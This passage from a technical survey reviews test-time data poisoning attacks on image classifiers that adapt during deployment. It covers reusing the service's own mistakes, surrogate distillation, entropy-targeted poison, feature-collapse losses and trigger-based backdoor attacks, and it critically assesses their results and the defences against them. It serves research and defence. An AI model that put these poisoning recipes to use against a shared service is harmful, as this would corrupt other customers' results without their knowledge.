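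The damage may also be short-lived. With DUA, each benign input dilutes the earlier ones, and at the lowest value of $m_t$, 500 benign inputs leave only about 8% of the old average. With TTT, after an attack with 100 poisoned images, the model recovered to 67.3% accuracy once it had processed 2,000 benign ones. A service handling thousands of images a second might receive that many in under a second, so the attacker would have to keep sending poisoned images to sustain the damage. However, customers whose requests arrive first after the attack still get bad results, as the TTT model's accuracy was only 29.5% after 50 benign images.

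Cong and colleagues' results for TENT don't really support their conclusion that recovery is inevitable. After 8,000 benign images, the poisoned TENT model was still 3 points below its starting accuracy and 8 points below a model that had received only the benign images. TENT has no running average that steadily dilutes old inputs, and it may not return to its original weights just because the traffic is benign again.

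Nguyen and Nguyen object that an untargeted attack of this kind isn't stealthy, because accuracy falls for everyone. An operator without labels for live traffic could still miss it, as with Wu and colleagues' attack. But the operator could periodically test a copy of the model on a small labelled dataset, much as Cong and colleagues did to measure the damage, and would easily notice a fall in accuracy from 63% to 26%.

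These results are from 2023 and concern methods published between 2020 and 2022. Su and colleagues later tested adaptation methods under what they considered more realistic assumptions and found them more robust than earlier work had suggested. However, Rifat et al. (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, report an attack that needs no labelled samples, roughly matches the strongest earlier attacks, and gets past existing defences with little difficulty. The two findings are compatible, since a method that resists a weak attacker can still fail against a stronger one. TePA's figures for a fresh model probably show what the attack can do under favourable conditions.

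### Sending the model's mistakes back to it

TePA's attacker ignores the service's answers. Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, describe an attack that uses those answers and almost nothing else. Their attacker doesn't know the model or the adaptation method, has no surrogate, and doesn't alter a single pixel. They need a set of pictures whose correct labels they know, and then they:

- choose a class to attack, such as dogs, and submit pictures of it;
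- compare the service's answers with the correct labels;
- keep the pictures the model got wrong and submit them again in later batches, adding new mistakes as they find them.

Hoang and colleagues call this Reusing Incorrect Predictions and present it as the first black-box attack on test-time adaptation. That claim depends partly on their classing TePA as white-box. They list access to the model's parameters among its requirements, which contradicts TePA's own threat model. Su and colleagues class TePA as grey-box, although its attacker doesn't know the initial weights. TePA's attacker needs to know the adaptation method but doesn't need to see any outputs. Hoang and colleagues' attack works without knowledge of the method, provided the attacker can see the model's outputs on their own inputs.

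The attack works because the service has no labels with which to detect the model's mistakes. If the model labels a dog as a cat, an adaptation method that trains on the model's own predictions will treat "cat" as the correct label and make the model more confident in it. Many newer methods also flip, slightly rotate or recolour each picture at random, and train the model to give all of these *augmented* copies the same label. This normally makes adaptation more effective, but when the model has misclassified a dog, it trains the model to label a range of similar pictures as cats too.

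Hoang and colleagues first study this in a model with two classes and a single number for each input. Inputs in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for the victim class and −1 for the other. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary between them is at 0.5. About 7% of the victim class lies on the wrong side of this boundary, and the attacker submits only these inputs. To imitate augmentation, the service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each input.

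If the model assigns a victim-class input at 0.4 to the other class, about 31% of its noisy copies will land above 0.5, on the victim class's side of the boundary, but carry the other class's label. These copies move the boundary to the right, so the model misclassifies more of the victim class and the attacker has more mistakes to use. A boundary at 1.0 misclassifies 16% of that class, and a boundary at 2.0 misclassifies half.

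In a 120-step simulation, this process made the model assign most inputs to a single class. This required both the attacker's selection of mistakes and the added noise. Without the noise, the boundary could still move, but the model did not fail completely.

Hoang and colleagues define *model collapse* more broadly than this extreme case. A model has collapsed if it has practically stopped predicting at least one class that still occurs in its inputs. They consider collapse irreversible unless the operator resets the weights. This makes sense for a model that trains on its own predictions, because if it never predicts "dog", no input, however obviously a dog, can produce a training label that would restore the class. After a collapse, the attacker could stop permanently, whereas TePA's attacker might have to keep sending poisoned inputs.

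### Which methods held

The benchmark covers seven methods, two from 2022 (CoTTA and EATA) and five from 2023 and 2024 (RMT, RoTTA, ROID, TRIBE and PeTTA). PeTTA is Hoang and colleagues' own earlier method. In each run, the attacker submitted 500 batches of up to 64 images with impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over a picture. The figures below are error rates averaged over all classes and the whole attack, with ten victim classes for each test set.

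| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack → attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack → attack | ImageNet-C, no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.9% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| CoTTA | 31.1 → 34.2% | 42.6 → 43.8% | 75.2 → 75.9% |
| EATA | 29.5 → 34.9% | 29.3 → 42.5% | 75.7 → 75.7% |
| RMT | 28.7 → 35.0% | 33.7 → 41.6% | 71.8 → 75.0% |
| ROID | 28.4 → 37.2% | 28.9 → 47.3% | 70.6 → 75.4% |
| TRIBE | 45.4 → 55.0% | 36.1 → 56.9% | 77.4 → 79.8% |
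| PeTTA | 33.9 → 47.0% | 36.3 → 46.2% | 74.4 → 81.7% |
| RoTTA | 44.9 → 58.7% | 37.5 → 53.5% | 81.1 → 82.4% |

Hoang and colleagues conclude that the two oldest methods, CoTTA and EATA, resisted the attack best. On CIFAR-10-C, the error on the worst class kept rising during the attack for RMT, RoTTA, ROID and TRIBE, but not for those two. They think CoTTA resisted because a slow-moving teacher supplies its labels, and EATA because it doesn't train on augmented copies. Experiments on a simpler baseline support both explanations. Stronger augmentation made the attack more damaging, while using the teacher's labels or slowing the updates reduced the damage without eliminating it.

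However, only CoTTA resisted the attack on all three test sets. EATA's error on CIFAR-100-C rose by 13 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the attack can succeed only if the method uses augmentation. Class imbalance may also be contributing, since the attacker's batches all come from one class and Niu and colleagues had already found that heavily unbalanced batches can harm adaptation. The benchmark compares the attack with ordinary traffic, not with batches of correctly classified pictures from a single class, so it doesn't separate the effect of the reused mistakes from that of the imbalance.

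The averages also show that the damage spread well beyond the victim class. On CIFAR-100-C, losing one class completely would raise the average error by at most one point, but for every method except CoTTA it rose by at least seven. Whether an operator would have been better off not adapting at all depends on the test set. On CIFAR-10-C, every method still made far fewer errors under attack than the unadapted model. On CIFAR-100-C, where the starting model already coped fairly well with corrupted pictures, every method did worse under attack than no adaptation. (CoTTA did so even without an attack.)

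The head-start objection is even more serious for this attack than for TePA, because the attacker fills the service's batches for 500 rounds, or up to 32,000 submissions. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack, like the earlier ones, takes over the stream of inputs for a long time. On a shared service, every batch would also contain other tenants' pictures, and the benchmark doesn't test how many of these it would take to stop the attack from working.

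### The same failure without an attacker

Hoang and colleagues point out that ordinary users could trigger this failure by accident. Someone who gets a wrong answer may well submit the same picture again, and the service can't distinguish this from an attack. A few retries probably wouldn't do much, given how many submissions the benchmark used. Automated customers are more of a concern. For example, a fixed camera could send nearly the same scene every second to a model that keeps getting it wrong. This risk is plausible, but Hoang and colleagues didn't simulate such traffic, and none of the other studies measured its effect.

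There is better evidence that adapted models can deteriorate through long use alone. Hoang et al. (2024), in *Uncovering the Risk of Model Collapsing in Self-Supervised Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, report that performance degrades over many rounds when a model keeps adapting to a stream in which the same conditions recur. TePA's simplest poison is noisy pictures, which a customer with a bad camera may also send innocently. When Cong and colleagues adapted models to one kind of corruption and tested them on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, although deliberate poison did the most harm. An operator therefore can't conclude from a drop in accuracy alone that someone attacked the model.

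## Poisoning a shared model without seeing other users' inputs

Su and colleagues set rules for what they call *realistic test-time data poisoning* and design an attack that follows them. Their attacker can neither see the victims' images, which Wu and colleagues allowed in their main experiments, nor have the service to themselves for a while, which TePA allowed. The attacker knows only the initial model and sees the service's outputs only for their own images. Those images are limited to a fixed share of the traffic, and any sent only to probe the model count towards the limit.

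The attack is untargeted, so the attacker aims to raise the error rate on everyone else's inputs. The attacker needs substitutes for the live model and for the victims' pictures.

### A surrogate that follows the live model

TePA's surrogate was a separate network that never changed after the attack began. Su and colleagues' surrogate starts as an exact copy of the initial model and then follows the live one. After each batch of poisoned images $M$, the attacker compares the class probabilities $p_x$ that the service returned for each image $x$ with the surrogate's own probabilities $q_x$, and takes ten gradient steps to bring the two together:

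$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}\frac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q_x)+\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,p_x)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. Training one model on another's outputs like this is called *distillation*. The surrogate is fairly easy to train because it starts with the right weights and only has to track how they change.

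The attacker prepares each new set of poisoned images by running 40 gradient steps on the surrogate. These steps send nothing to the service, so they can't change the live model.

The method uses the full set of probabilities the service returns. If the service returned only the top label, the attacker would have much less information for training the surrogate. The method also works best when the attacker's outputs depend only on the attacker's own inputs. If the service normalises the attacker's images together with other users' images, the returned probabilities will partly reflect images the attacker can't see, and the surrogate can't reproduce their effect. The experiments seem to avoid this problem because the attacker's images fill whole batches.

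### The attacker's own images in place of the victims'

Wu and colleagues' attacker searched for images that raised the loss on the victims' pictures. An attacker who can't see those pictures could use some of their own as stand-ins, put them in a simulated batch with the poisoned images, and raise the loss on the stand-ins. Su and colleagues found that this works badly. The search ends up skewing the batch statistics that the stand-ins share with the poisoned images, which has little effect on a picture in another batch. In a plot of the model's internal features, the poisoned images lay far from the benign ones. The stand-ins also take up half of each batch, which is wasteful if the attacker can submit only a limited number of images.

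They therefore drop the stand-ins and compute the attack loss on the poisoned images themselves. On its own, this produces an ordinary adversarial example, an image that fools the model about that one image. To make the effect carry over to other people's pictures, they require the poisoned images to keep roughly the same internal features as the clean images they came from. At each normalisation layer $l$, they take the features of the clean image just before normalisation, compute their mean $\mu^l$ and covariance $\Sigma^l$ over all the positions in the picture, and do the same for the poisoned version ($\tilde\mu^l$ and $\tilde\Sigma^l$). They then treat both sets of features as normal distributions and penalise the distance between them:

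$$\min_M\;\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(x)+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\lambda_l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu^l,\Sigma^l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde\mu^l,\tilde\Sigma^l)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers. Each penalty weight $\lambda_l$ starts at zero and grows as long as the features in that layer differ. Because the search only penalizes violations of the constraint, the finished images might not satisfy it exactly. *FedPoisonTTP* later reused both the distilled surrogate and this feature constraint in federated adaptation, where users pool their updates.

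Su and colleagues' argument for why the effect should reach unseen inputs has two steps. Write $\bar M$ for the attacker's images before poisoning and $B$ for other people's inputs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{\bar M}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{B}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}].$$

The feature constraint is meant to secure the left-hand approximation, and the right-hand one assumes that the attacker's clean images resemble everyone else's.

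Taken literally, the left-hand approximation implies that the attack would do nothing. If the poisoned images matched their clean originals in every feature, the model would classify both the same way. The attack can work because the constraint covers only means and covariances and excludes the final layer, where the features determine the class. The argument also compares losses under a single fixed model, but the harm comes from the model changing.

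An explanation in the paper's appendix is more convincing, though it describes a mechanism and isn't a proof. As in Hoang and colleagues' attack, the model reinforces its own mistakes. If a poisoned picture of a truck has the same early features as other foggy trucks but the model classifies it as a ship, the update strengthens the link between those features and "ship". The model is then more likely to classify the next foggy truck as a ship, whoever sends it.

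The attacker can't enforce the right-hand approximation because they never see the other users' inputs, which they would have to match. In the experiments, it holds almost automatically because the attacker's images and everyone else's come from the same stream of corrupted test pictures. On a real service, the attacker would have to guess what other tenants send. Poisoned inputs made from sharp street scenes might affect a customer who uploads blurred product photographs much less.

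### High-entropy and low-entropy poison

The choice of attack loss depends on how the service adapts. TENT and RPL train on every input, including those the model is unsure about. TePA exploits this by making predictions as undecided as possible, but the undecided model may still lean towards the right class, in which case the update helps it. Su and colleagues' *notch high-entropy* attack rules this out by aiming for a prediction $Q$ that gives the true class $y$ no probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other $K-1$ classes:

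$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NHE}}(x)=-\sum_{k}Q_k\log q_x(k),\qquad Q_k=\begin{cases}0 & k=y\\ \frac{1}{K-1} & k\neq y\end{cases}$$

With ten classes, each wrong class gets 11.1%. An image that hit this target exactly would not cause TENT to change the model, and neither would a completely undecided prediction. In practice, one wrong class will be slightly more probable than the others, and minimising the entropy pushes the model towards it.

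EATA and SAR skip uncertain inputs, so high-entropy poison often fails to reach the update. The *balanced low-entropy* attack instead makes the model confident in a wrong class. Simply maximising the error tends to push many images towards the same wrong class, and some adaptation methods, including EATA and ROID, give less weight to inputs from a class they have seen too often. The attack therefore assigns a different wrong class to each true class. If $C_{k,j}$ is a running average of the probability that the surrogate gives class $j$ on the attacker's pictures of class $k$, the attacker looks for the one-to-one assignment $m$ that maximises

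$$\sum_k C_{k,m(k)},\qquad m(k)\neq k.$$

This might send cats to "dog" and trucks to "car", mistakes the model is already inclined to make. (The paper's code picks the strongest remaining pair each time, which is quicker but may miss the best overall assignment.)

Both attacks use the correct labels of the attacker's own images. That is a modest requirement, since anyone can start from labelled pictures.

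### Separate batches

The main text of the paper doesn't make clear whether the attacker's images share a batch with other users' images. Its notation and pseudo-code combine poisoned and benign inputs into one minibatch, but the appendix describes placing poisoned minibatches between benign ones. Su and colleagues' objection to the stand-ins also makes sense only if the poison has to work on images in other batches.

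If an attacker's inputs and another user's inputs are in separate batches, the attacker can affect that user's results only through state the model keeps from one batch to the next. A service that only recomputed its statistics for each batch, or that restored its weights after every batch, would therefore be immune.

The attacker's batches are either spread evenly through the stream (the *uniform* schedule) or concentrated in a short period (the *non-uniform* schedule). By default the attacker supplies half the images, so under the uniform schedule roughly every other batch is theirs. A service that groups requests by arrival time would rarely fill a whole batch with one customer's inputs, let alone every second batch. With mixed batches, the attacker would gain access to the victims' batch statistics, but benign images would dilute each poisoned update and make the surrogate less accurate.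 The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

### Results

The table gives error rates on benign inputs under the uniform schedule, at the highest corruption severity. Among the methods listed, TTAC adapts the whole feature extractor by matching its features to those of the training data, and ROID continually averages the live model with the original. "Best earlier attack" is the most damaging of the older attacks that Su and colleagues adapted to their rules.

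| Test set | Method | No attack | Best earlier attack | Low-entropy | High-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 19.72% | 33.78% | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| CIFAR-10-C | RPL | 21.00% | 26.62% | 51.99% | 72.40% |
| CIFAR-10-C | EATA | 18.03% | 23.37% | 45.20% | 29.73% |
| CIFAR-10-C | TTAC | 17.41% | 18.69% | 34.00% | 18.67% |
| CIFAR-10-C | SAR | 18.94% | 19.90% | 26.80% | 24.56% |
| CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA | 16.46% | 18.34% | 18.12% | 17.54% |
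| CIFAR-10-C | ROID | 16.37% | 19.12% | 19.06% | 17.00% |
| ImageNet-C | TENT | 63.49% | 75.36% | 68.04% | 78.03% |
| ImageNet-C | SAR | 61.26% | 64.90% | 64.31% | 72.58% |
| ImageNet-C | CoTTA | 63.02% | 68.83% | 66.40% | 63.84% |
| ImageNet-C | ROID | 53.42% | 59.89% | 57.10% | 57.72% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the high-entropy attack left TENT far worse than the unadapted model, which misclassified 43.81% of the images. The low-entropy attack damaged EATA more than the high-entropy attack did, as EATA's design would suggest. CoTTA's error never exceeded 18.34% under the uniform schedule and reached 20.86% under the non-uniform one, still a small increase from 16.18%.

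CoTTA was less robust on ImageNet-C. The simplest attack in the comparison hurt both CoTTA and ROID most. It maximises the model's error on the attacker's own images, using only the initial weights. It raised CoTTA's error by almost six percentage points under the uniform schedule and by almost ten, from 62.51% to 72.39%, under the non-uniform one. Even so, every method's error stayed below the unadapted model's, which was about 82%, so an operator would still have been better off adapting the model.

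On CIFAR-100-C, the high-entropy attack raised TENT's error from 60.25% to 92.08%. But even without an attack, TENT did worse than the unadapted model, whose error was 46.23%. Two of the older attacks reduced TENT's error, one of them to 33.87%, possibly because the poisoned images slowed a collapse that was already under way. An increase over the no-attack error is therefore an unreliable measure of harm when the method is already unstable.

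An attack's success at making the model misclassify the attacker's own image poorly predicted how much it would harm other users' results. AutoAttack, a strong standard set of adversarial attacks, raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C only to 26.29%.

These figures assume a very large attacker. Su and colleagues also tried smaller shares of the stream on CIFAR-10-C:

| Method and attack | No attack | 10% of the stream | 20% | 50% |
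|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, high-entropy | about 20% | 39.20% | 62.19% | 73.86% |
| EATA, low-entropy | about 18% | 22.20% | 28.29% | 45.20% |
| SAR, low-entropy | about 19% | 19.90% | 21.30% | 26.80% |

The paper concludes that the attacks work at any share. That is fair for TENT, but at a 10% share the attack adds only about four points to EATA's error and one to SAR's.

A 50% share would also take a lot of computation. On a service handling 10,000 images a second, the attacker would have to supply 5,000 of them and run 40 forward and backward passes through the surrogate to prepare each one. If the service makes one such pass per image, the attacker needs about 20 times as much computation as the service. They could avoid most of this by preparing images in advance, but they would have to use an older copy of the model.

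The perturbation budget is also large. Each colour value may change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77/255, while many other papers allow 8/255 or 16/255. Su and colleagues argue that heavy corruption makes the noise hard to notice. The attack on TENT probably doesn't need that much. When they cut the search to ten steps of 0.01, which can't change a value by more than 26/255, TENT's error still reached 66.95%.

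### What seeing the live weights is worth

Su and colleagues reran both attacks with the poison prepared on the initial model, on the surrogate and on the live model. Their comparison is the most direct measurement covered so far of what an attacker gains by seeing the live weights. The figures are error rates on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over TENT, EATA and SAR. The average without an attack is 18.90%.

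| Poison prepared on | High-entropy, with feature constraint | High-entropy, without | Low-entropy, with feature constraint | Low-entropy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 26.38% | 35.43% | 27.74% | 19.29% |
| Surrogate | 42.72% | 38.07% | 42.02% | 20.03% |
| Live model | 42.46% | 37.81% | 45.48% | 23.45% |

For the high-entropy attack with the feature constraint, using the live weights gave no advantage, with an error of 42.46% against 42.72% with the surrogate. For the low-entropy attack, the live weights raised error by about 3.5 points, mostly because of EATA, whose error rose from 45.20% to 52.32%. A possible reason is that the live model must be confident about low-entropy poison for it to pass EATA's filter, and crafting such poison takes a more accurate copy of the model. The results on CIFAR-100-C were similar, with a gap of under half a point for the high-entropy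 attack and about 2.5 points for the low-entropy one.

Keeping the live weights secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker has the initial weights and can see full probabilities for their own inputs. Seeing those probabilities helps the attacker more than seeing the live weights. Without the probabilities, the attacker has to work from the initial model, which gave a best high-entropy result of 35.43% and a best low-entropy result of 27.74%. Using the surrogate improved these by about 7 and 14 percentage points.

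The low-entropy attack did almost nothing without the feature constraint. The constraint had a mixed effect on the high-entropy attack, and weakened it on the initial model. All of these comparisons use an attacker with half the traffic, who gets a steady supply of outputs to train the surrogate on. With a 10% share, the live model would change more between the attacker's queries, and having the live weights might help the attacker more.

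### An attack without anyone's labels

Wu and colleagues' untargeted attack also needs the correct labels of other users' inputs. Rifat et al. replaced these labels with the model's own predictions, which made the attack much weaker. Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, the attack raised the error from 19.72% to 33.62% with correct labels but only to 20.67% with predicted ones. They attribute this to mistakes in the predictions, but that may not be the whole explanation, because about four in five predictions were correct.

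Their alternative, the *Feature Collapse Attack* (FCA), ignores class labels and works on the features in the network's last layer before classification. It draws on *neural collapse*, a pattern that researchers have observed in networks after long training. The features of each class bunch tightly around their average, or *centroid*, the centroids end up equally far from the overall average, and the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest centroid. FCA tries to undo this for the benign inputs by combining three terms:

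- The nearest-centroid term pushes each input's features away from the centroid of its predicted class.
- The collapse term pulls all the features towards the average of the whole batch, so that the classes become harder to tell apart.
- The scattering term moves each input's features as far as possible from where they were before the model adapted, with more weight on inputs the model was confident about.

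At each of 100 steps, the attacker simulates the service's adaptation and adjusts the malicious images to increase the combined loss. In the main experiments, the attacker controls 40 of the 200 images in a batch and may change each pixel by at most 8/255.

Rifat et al. motivate the design with a theorem that splits the model's risk into its existing errors plus the chance that a small perturbation changes a prediction multiplied by the chance that the prediction was right. The proof treats those two chances as independent, but they probably aren't, since predictions that are easy to change are also more likely to be wrong. The theorem is therefore better read as a rough guide to the design.

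The scattering term accounts for most of the attack's effect. Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, it alone raised the error to 33.11%, compared with 20.93% for the nearest-centroid term, 23.01% for the collapse term and 37.95% for all three together. The centroids provide little information when a small batch has many classes. On ImageNet-C, with 160 benign images and 1,000 classes, many images would be the only member of their predicted class and therefore their own centroid.

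The error rates for TENT were:

| Test set | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, correct labels | The same, predicted labels | FCA | FCA, initial weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.72% | 33.62% | 20.67% | 37.95% | 35.98% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 49.39% | 62.64% | 52.67% | 62.21% | 60.04% |
| ImageNet-C | 42.33% | 50.65% | 45.11% | 50.63% | 48.55% |

FCA thus matched or beat the attack that had the correct labels. Its effect shrank gradually as the share of malicious images fell. With ten malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, or 5% of the batch, TENT's error was 24.81%, about five points above normal.

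The last column gives another estimate of how much access to the live weights helps the attacker, about two points. Even that may be too high, because some of the gap may be variation between runs. Rifat et al. report a drop of nearly three points on CIFAR-10-C for a service that only recomputes its batch statistics. Such a service never changes its weights, so the attacker should know just as much in both cases.

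Su and colleagues' attack lost much more of its effectiveness than this when the attacker worked from the initial model. The difference probably comes from how the two attacks work. FCA's malicious images share a batch with their victims, and the attack did as much damage to the service that only recomputes its statistics (38.87%) as to TENT (37.95%). It therefore seems to work mainly through batch statistics, which small changes to the weights don't affect much. Su and colleagues' poison has to make the model learn something false, which depends more closely on what the live model currently predicts.

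### Whether earlier work overstated the risk

Su and colleagues argue that earlier attacks assumed too much and may have made adaptation look more dangerous than it is. FCA doesn't resolve this because it removes only the need for labels. Nguyen and Nguyen list it as an attack without access to user data, but all three of its terms use the features of other people's inputs. In their test with initial weights, Rifat et al. remove only the attacker's access to the updated weights.

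| | Wu and colleagues, untargeted | Su and colleagues | Rifat et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Live | Initial, then a surrogate | Live, or initial in one test |
| Other users' inputs | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| Correct labels needed | For other users' inputs | For the attacker's own images | None |
| Attacker's share | 10–20% of the batch | 50% of the stream | 20% of the batch |
| Largest pixel change | No limit | About 77/255 | 8/255 |
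| Main route | Batch statistics | Carried-over state | Batch statistics |

The benchmark offers some support for the claim. Under Su and colleagues' rules, Wu and colleagues' attack raised EATA's error on CIFAR-10-C by less than one point and TENT's by about six. But the rules also seem to put the attacker and the victims in separate batches, and the attack works mainly through a shared batch. These results are therefore weak evidence about a service that mixes tenants in one batch. When Wu and colleagues hid the benign inputs from the attacker but kept the shared batch, the attack still mostly succeeded, although that attacker knew the live weights and had the victim's picture.

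The claim is hardest to defend for TENT and RPL, which both had error rates above 70% on CIFAR-10-C under rules designed to be realistic. TENT's error almost doubled when the attacker sent only a tenth of the traffic. Su and colleagues' rules strictly limit what the attacker may know but only loosely limit how much they may send, so the results could overstate the danger from a small customer and understate the danger from a well-informed one.

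CoTTA is the best evidence that some methods are safer than people had thought, and Su and colleagues' tests of possible defences also support using its slow-moving teacher. However, they designed their two attack losses to exploit entropy minimisation and get past confidence filters, and neither targets a teacher of this kind. Nguyen and Nguyen tested an attack that affects only specially marked inputs. At first it succeeded about 13% of the time against CoTTA. This rose to about 41% when they blurred, cropped and flipped the attacker's images, even though they hadn't optimised the attack against the teacher.

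## A trigger attack that spares everyone else in the batch

Ruining everyone's results risks detection, and targeting a single picture requires having that picture. Nguyen and Nguyen describe an attack meant to avoid both problems. The attacker chooses a mark, or *trigger*, such as a small patch, and a target label, and tries to make the service give that label to any input that carries the mark, whoever sends it. For all other inputs, the attacker tries to keep the mix of predicted labels close to normal, so that the operator has no reason to investigate.

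The attack spares other users only in the sense that it barely changes how many inputs receive each label. Many of the individual labels can still be wrong. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack cut average accuracy on unmarked inputs from about 74% to about 44%.

### Why forcing a label is conspicuous

A service has no correct labels for its live traffic, but it can count how often the model predicts each class. If an attacker pushes some inputs in a batch towards "ship", the change in the shared statistics also pulls similar pictures towards "ship", and the count for that class jumps.

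Nguyen and Nguyen measure this with the KL divergence between the label distributions with and without an attack. On CIFAR-10-C, the divergence was above 0.03 for FCA, the feature-collapse attack by Rifat et al., and about 0.006 for their own attack. With ten equally common classes, 0.03 roughly corresponds to one class rising from 10% of predictions to 18%, and 0.006 to one class rising from 10% to 13–14%.

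Nguyen and Nguyen call the earlier attacks "class-wise targeted". The term is awkward because FCA and Su and colleagues' attack were originally untargeted, and they write in an appendix that existing attacks mainly cause untargeted damage. Wu and colleagues' stealthy version was already inconspicuous, since it did little harm to other users' results, but its attacker could read the whole batch and so check the effect on each benign input. Staying inconspicuous without seeing those inputs is harder.

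### How the mark reaches someone else's picture

The idea comes from *backdoor attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with a model so that a trigger in a later input produces a response the attacker chose. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a square pattern that makes a classifier misread a stop sign, and notes that the model must behave normally without the trigger for the attack to go undetected. Planting a backdoor normally requires access to the training data or the weights before deployment. In the batch attack, the deployed model has not been tampered with, and the attacker's inputs produce similar behaviour while the service is running.

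The mark can take forms such as stickers, faint patterns spread across the whole picture, and natural accessories like glasses, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). An attacker could put a sticker on a road sign and wait for other companies' cameras to photograph it. They could also mark content before a customer obtains it, for example by publishing a product picture that a retailer later sends to the classification service. In both cases, the attacker never sees the input that the service processes.

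This attacker can't read any of the victims' inputs but alters the ones to be misclassified, so whether this counts as having no access to victims' data depends on what "access" means. The attack assumes less than the ability to read the batch, but it still requires some influence over the victims' data. The attacker may have no way to mark scans that a hospital submits only from its own machines, but marking a few street photographs or customer uploads submitted by a company could be easy.

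The attack still violates isolation, because changing only what other tenants send changes the results for the same marked pictures. With TENT on CIFAR-10-C, marked pictures received the target label 2.85% of the time without the attack and 89.59% with it. The mark alone does almost nothing to favour the target label, since 2.85% is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. The model got 25.7% of unmarked pictures wrong, and those errors are spread over nine wrong labels.

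The experiments support the upstream route better than the physical one. One trigger is a patch pattern in the four corners of the image, sized at 15% of the image. The other, SIG, is a wave pattern over the whole image with an amplitude of 16/255. The software adds both the same way every time. A sticker in the street would vary in size, angle and lighting, and wouldn't normally appear in all four corners of the frame.

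### Rehearsing on the attacker's own pictures

Since the attacker can't see any victim's input, they practise on their own pictures. They need only the initial model and never query the live service. In each of 500 rounds, the attacker:

- draws a batch from their own pictures and divides it into mock victims (5% to 20%), support inputs (40% to 60%) and mock benign inputs (the rest);
- adds the trigger to the mock victims and the current perturbations to the support inputs, and leaves the mock benign inputs alone;
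- runs the initial model on the mixed batch and computes one loss for success and one for stealth;
- adjusts the perturbations, keeping every pixel within 16/255 of its original value.

After the last round, the attacker adds the perturbations to all their pictures and submits them. The real victims and benign users now fill the other two roles. Varying the proportions during rehearsal prepares the attack for batches whose composition the attacker can't predict. The attacker also benefits from doing all the preparation offline. As with Su and colleagues' attack, the attacker's pictures need to resemble everyone else's, and in the experiments they come from the same test sets.

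Nguyen and Nguyen describe this as meta-learning that simulates adaptation at deployment, but the published algorithm computes both losses on the initial model and doesn't simulate the service's update to the weights. It reproduces only the effect of inputs sharing batch statistics. Their derivation also uses the batch mean and variance. The attack therefore relies on essentially the same mechanism as Wu and colleagues' and works only if the attacker's inputs are in the victim's batch.

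The weight update still seems to affect the results. With the patch trigger on CIFAR-10-C, the attack's success rate was 79.28% against TENT and 93.33% against SAR. Both methods recompute batch statistics, so the difference probably comes from how they change the weights. A test against a service that only recomputes its statistics would separate the effect of the statistics from that of the weight update, but Nguyen and Nguyen don't report one.

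### Why success and stealth conflict

Let $\hat V$ be the marked mock victims, $\hat S$ the perturbed support inputs, $B$ the mock benign inputs and $\delta$ the perturbations. The attack loss is a classification loss for the target label $y_{\text{tgt}}$, evaluated only on the mock victims but with statistics from the whole batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\delta)=\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_0}(\hat V),\,y_{\text{tgt}}\big),\qquad \text{with } \mu,\sigma^2 \text{ computed over } [\hat V,\hat S,B].$$

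The stealth loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{stl}}$, penalises changes in the distribution of predicted labels. The attacker wants both losses to be low, but lowering one often raises the other.

The conflict arises because each batch normalisation layer applies the same shift and rescaling to every input in the batch, so the attacker can treat marked inputs differently only if the mark gives them unusual activations. Suppose that in one channel the unmarked pictures have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a marked picture produces a 3. If the attacker fills half the batch with pictures that produce 0, the standard deviation falls to 0.71. The marked picture's normalised activation rises from 3 to 4.2, while that of an unmarked picture with an activation of 1 rises only to 1.4. Later layers may turn the marked picture's larger activation into the target label. But the unmarked picture's activation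 has also changed, and a real attack makes such changes across many channels.

A simple way to handle two losses is to add them and follow the gradient of the sum. When Nguyen and Nguyen did this, success fell to about half of what the attack loss achieved alone. Standard methods for training on several objectives also look for a balance between them, which doesn't suit this attacker because an inconspicuous attack that fails is useless.

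### The attack-first update

Write $a$ for the gradient of the attack loss and $c$ for the gradient of the stealth loss. A small step of size $\eta$ against a direction $d$ lowers the attack loss by about $\eta\,a^\top d$ and the stealth loss by about $\eta\,c^\top d$. The method looks for a $d$ that does as well as possible on the least favourable mixture of the two, but it requires $d$ to stay close to $a$:

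$$\max_d\;\min_{w\in[0,1]}\;\big(wa+(1-w)c\big)^\top d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d-a\|_M\le\gamma\|a\|.$$

The constant $\gamma$, set to 0.5, limits how far the step may depart from the attack gradient. The distance on the left, $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top M v}$, uses a matrix that makes some departures more expensive than others:

$$M=I+\lambda uu^\top,\qquad \lambda=\kappa(1-s).$$

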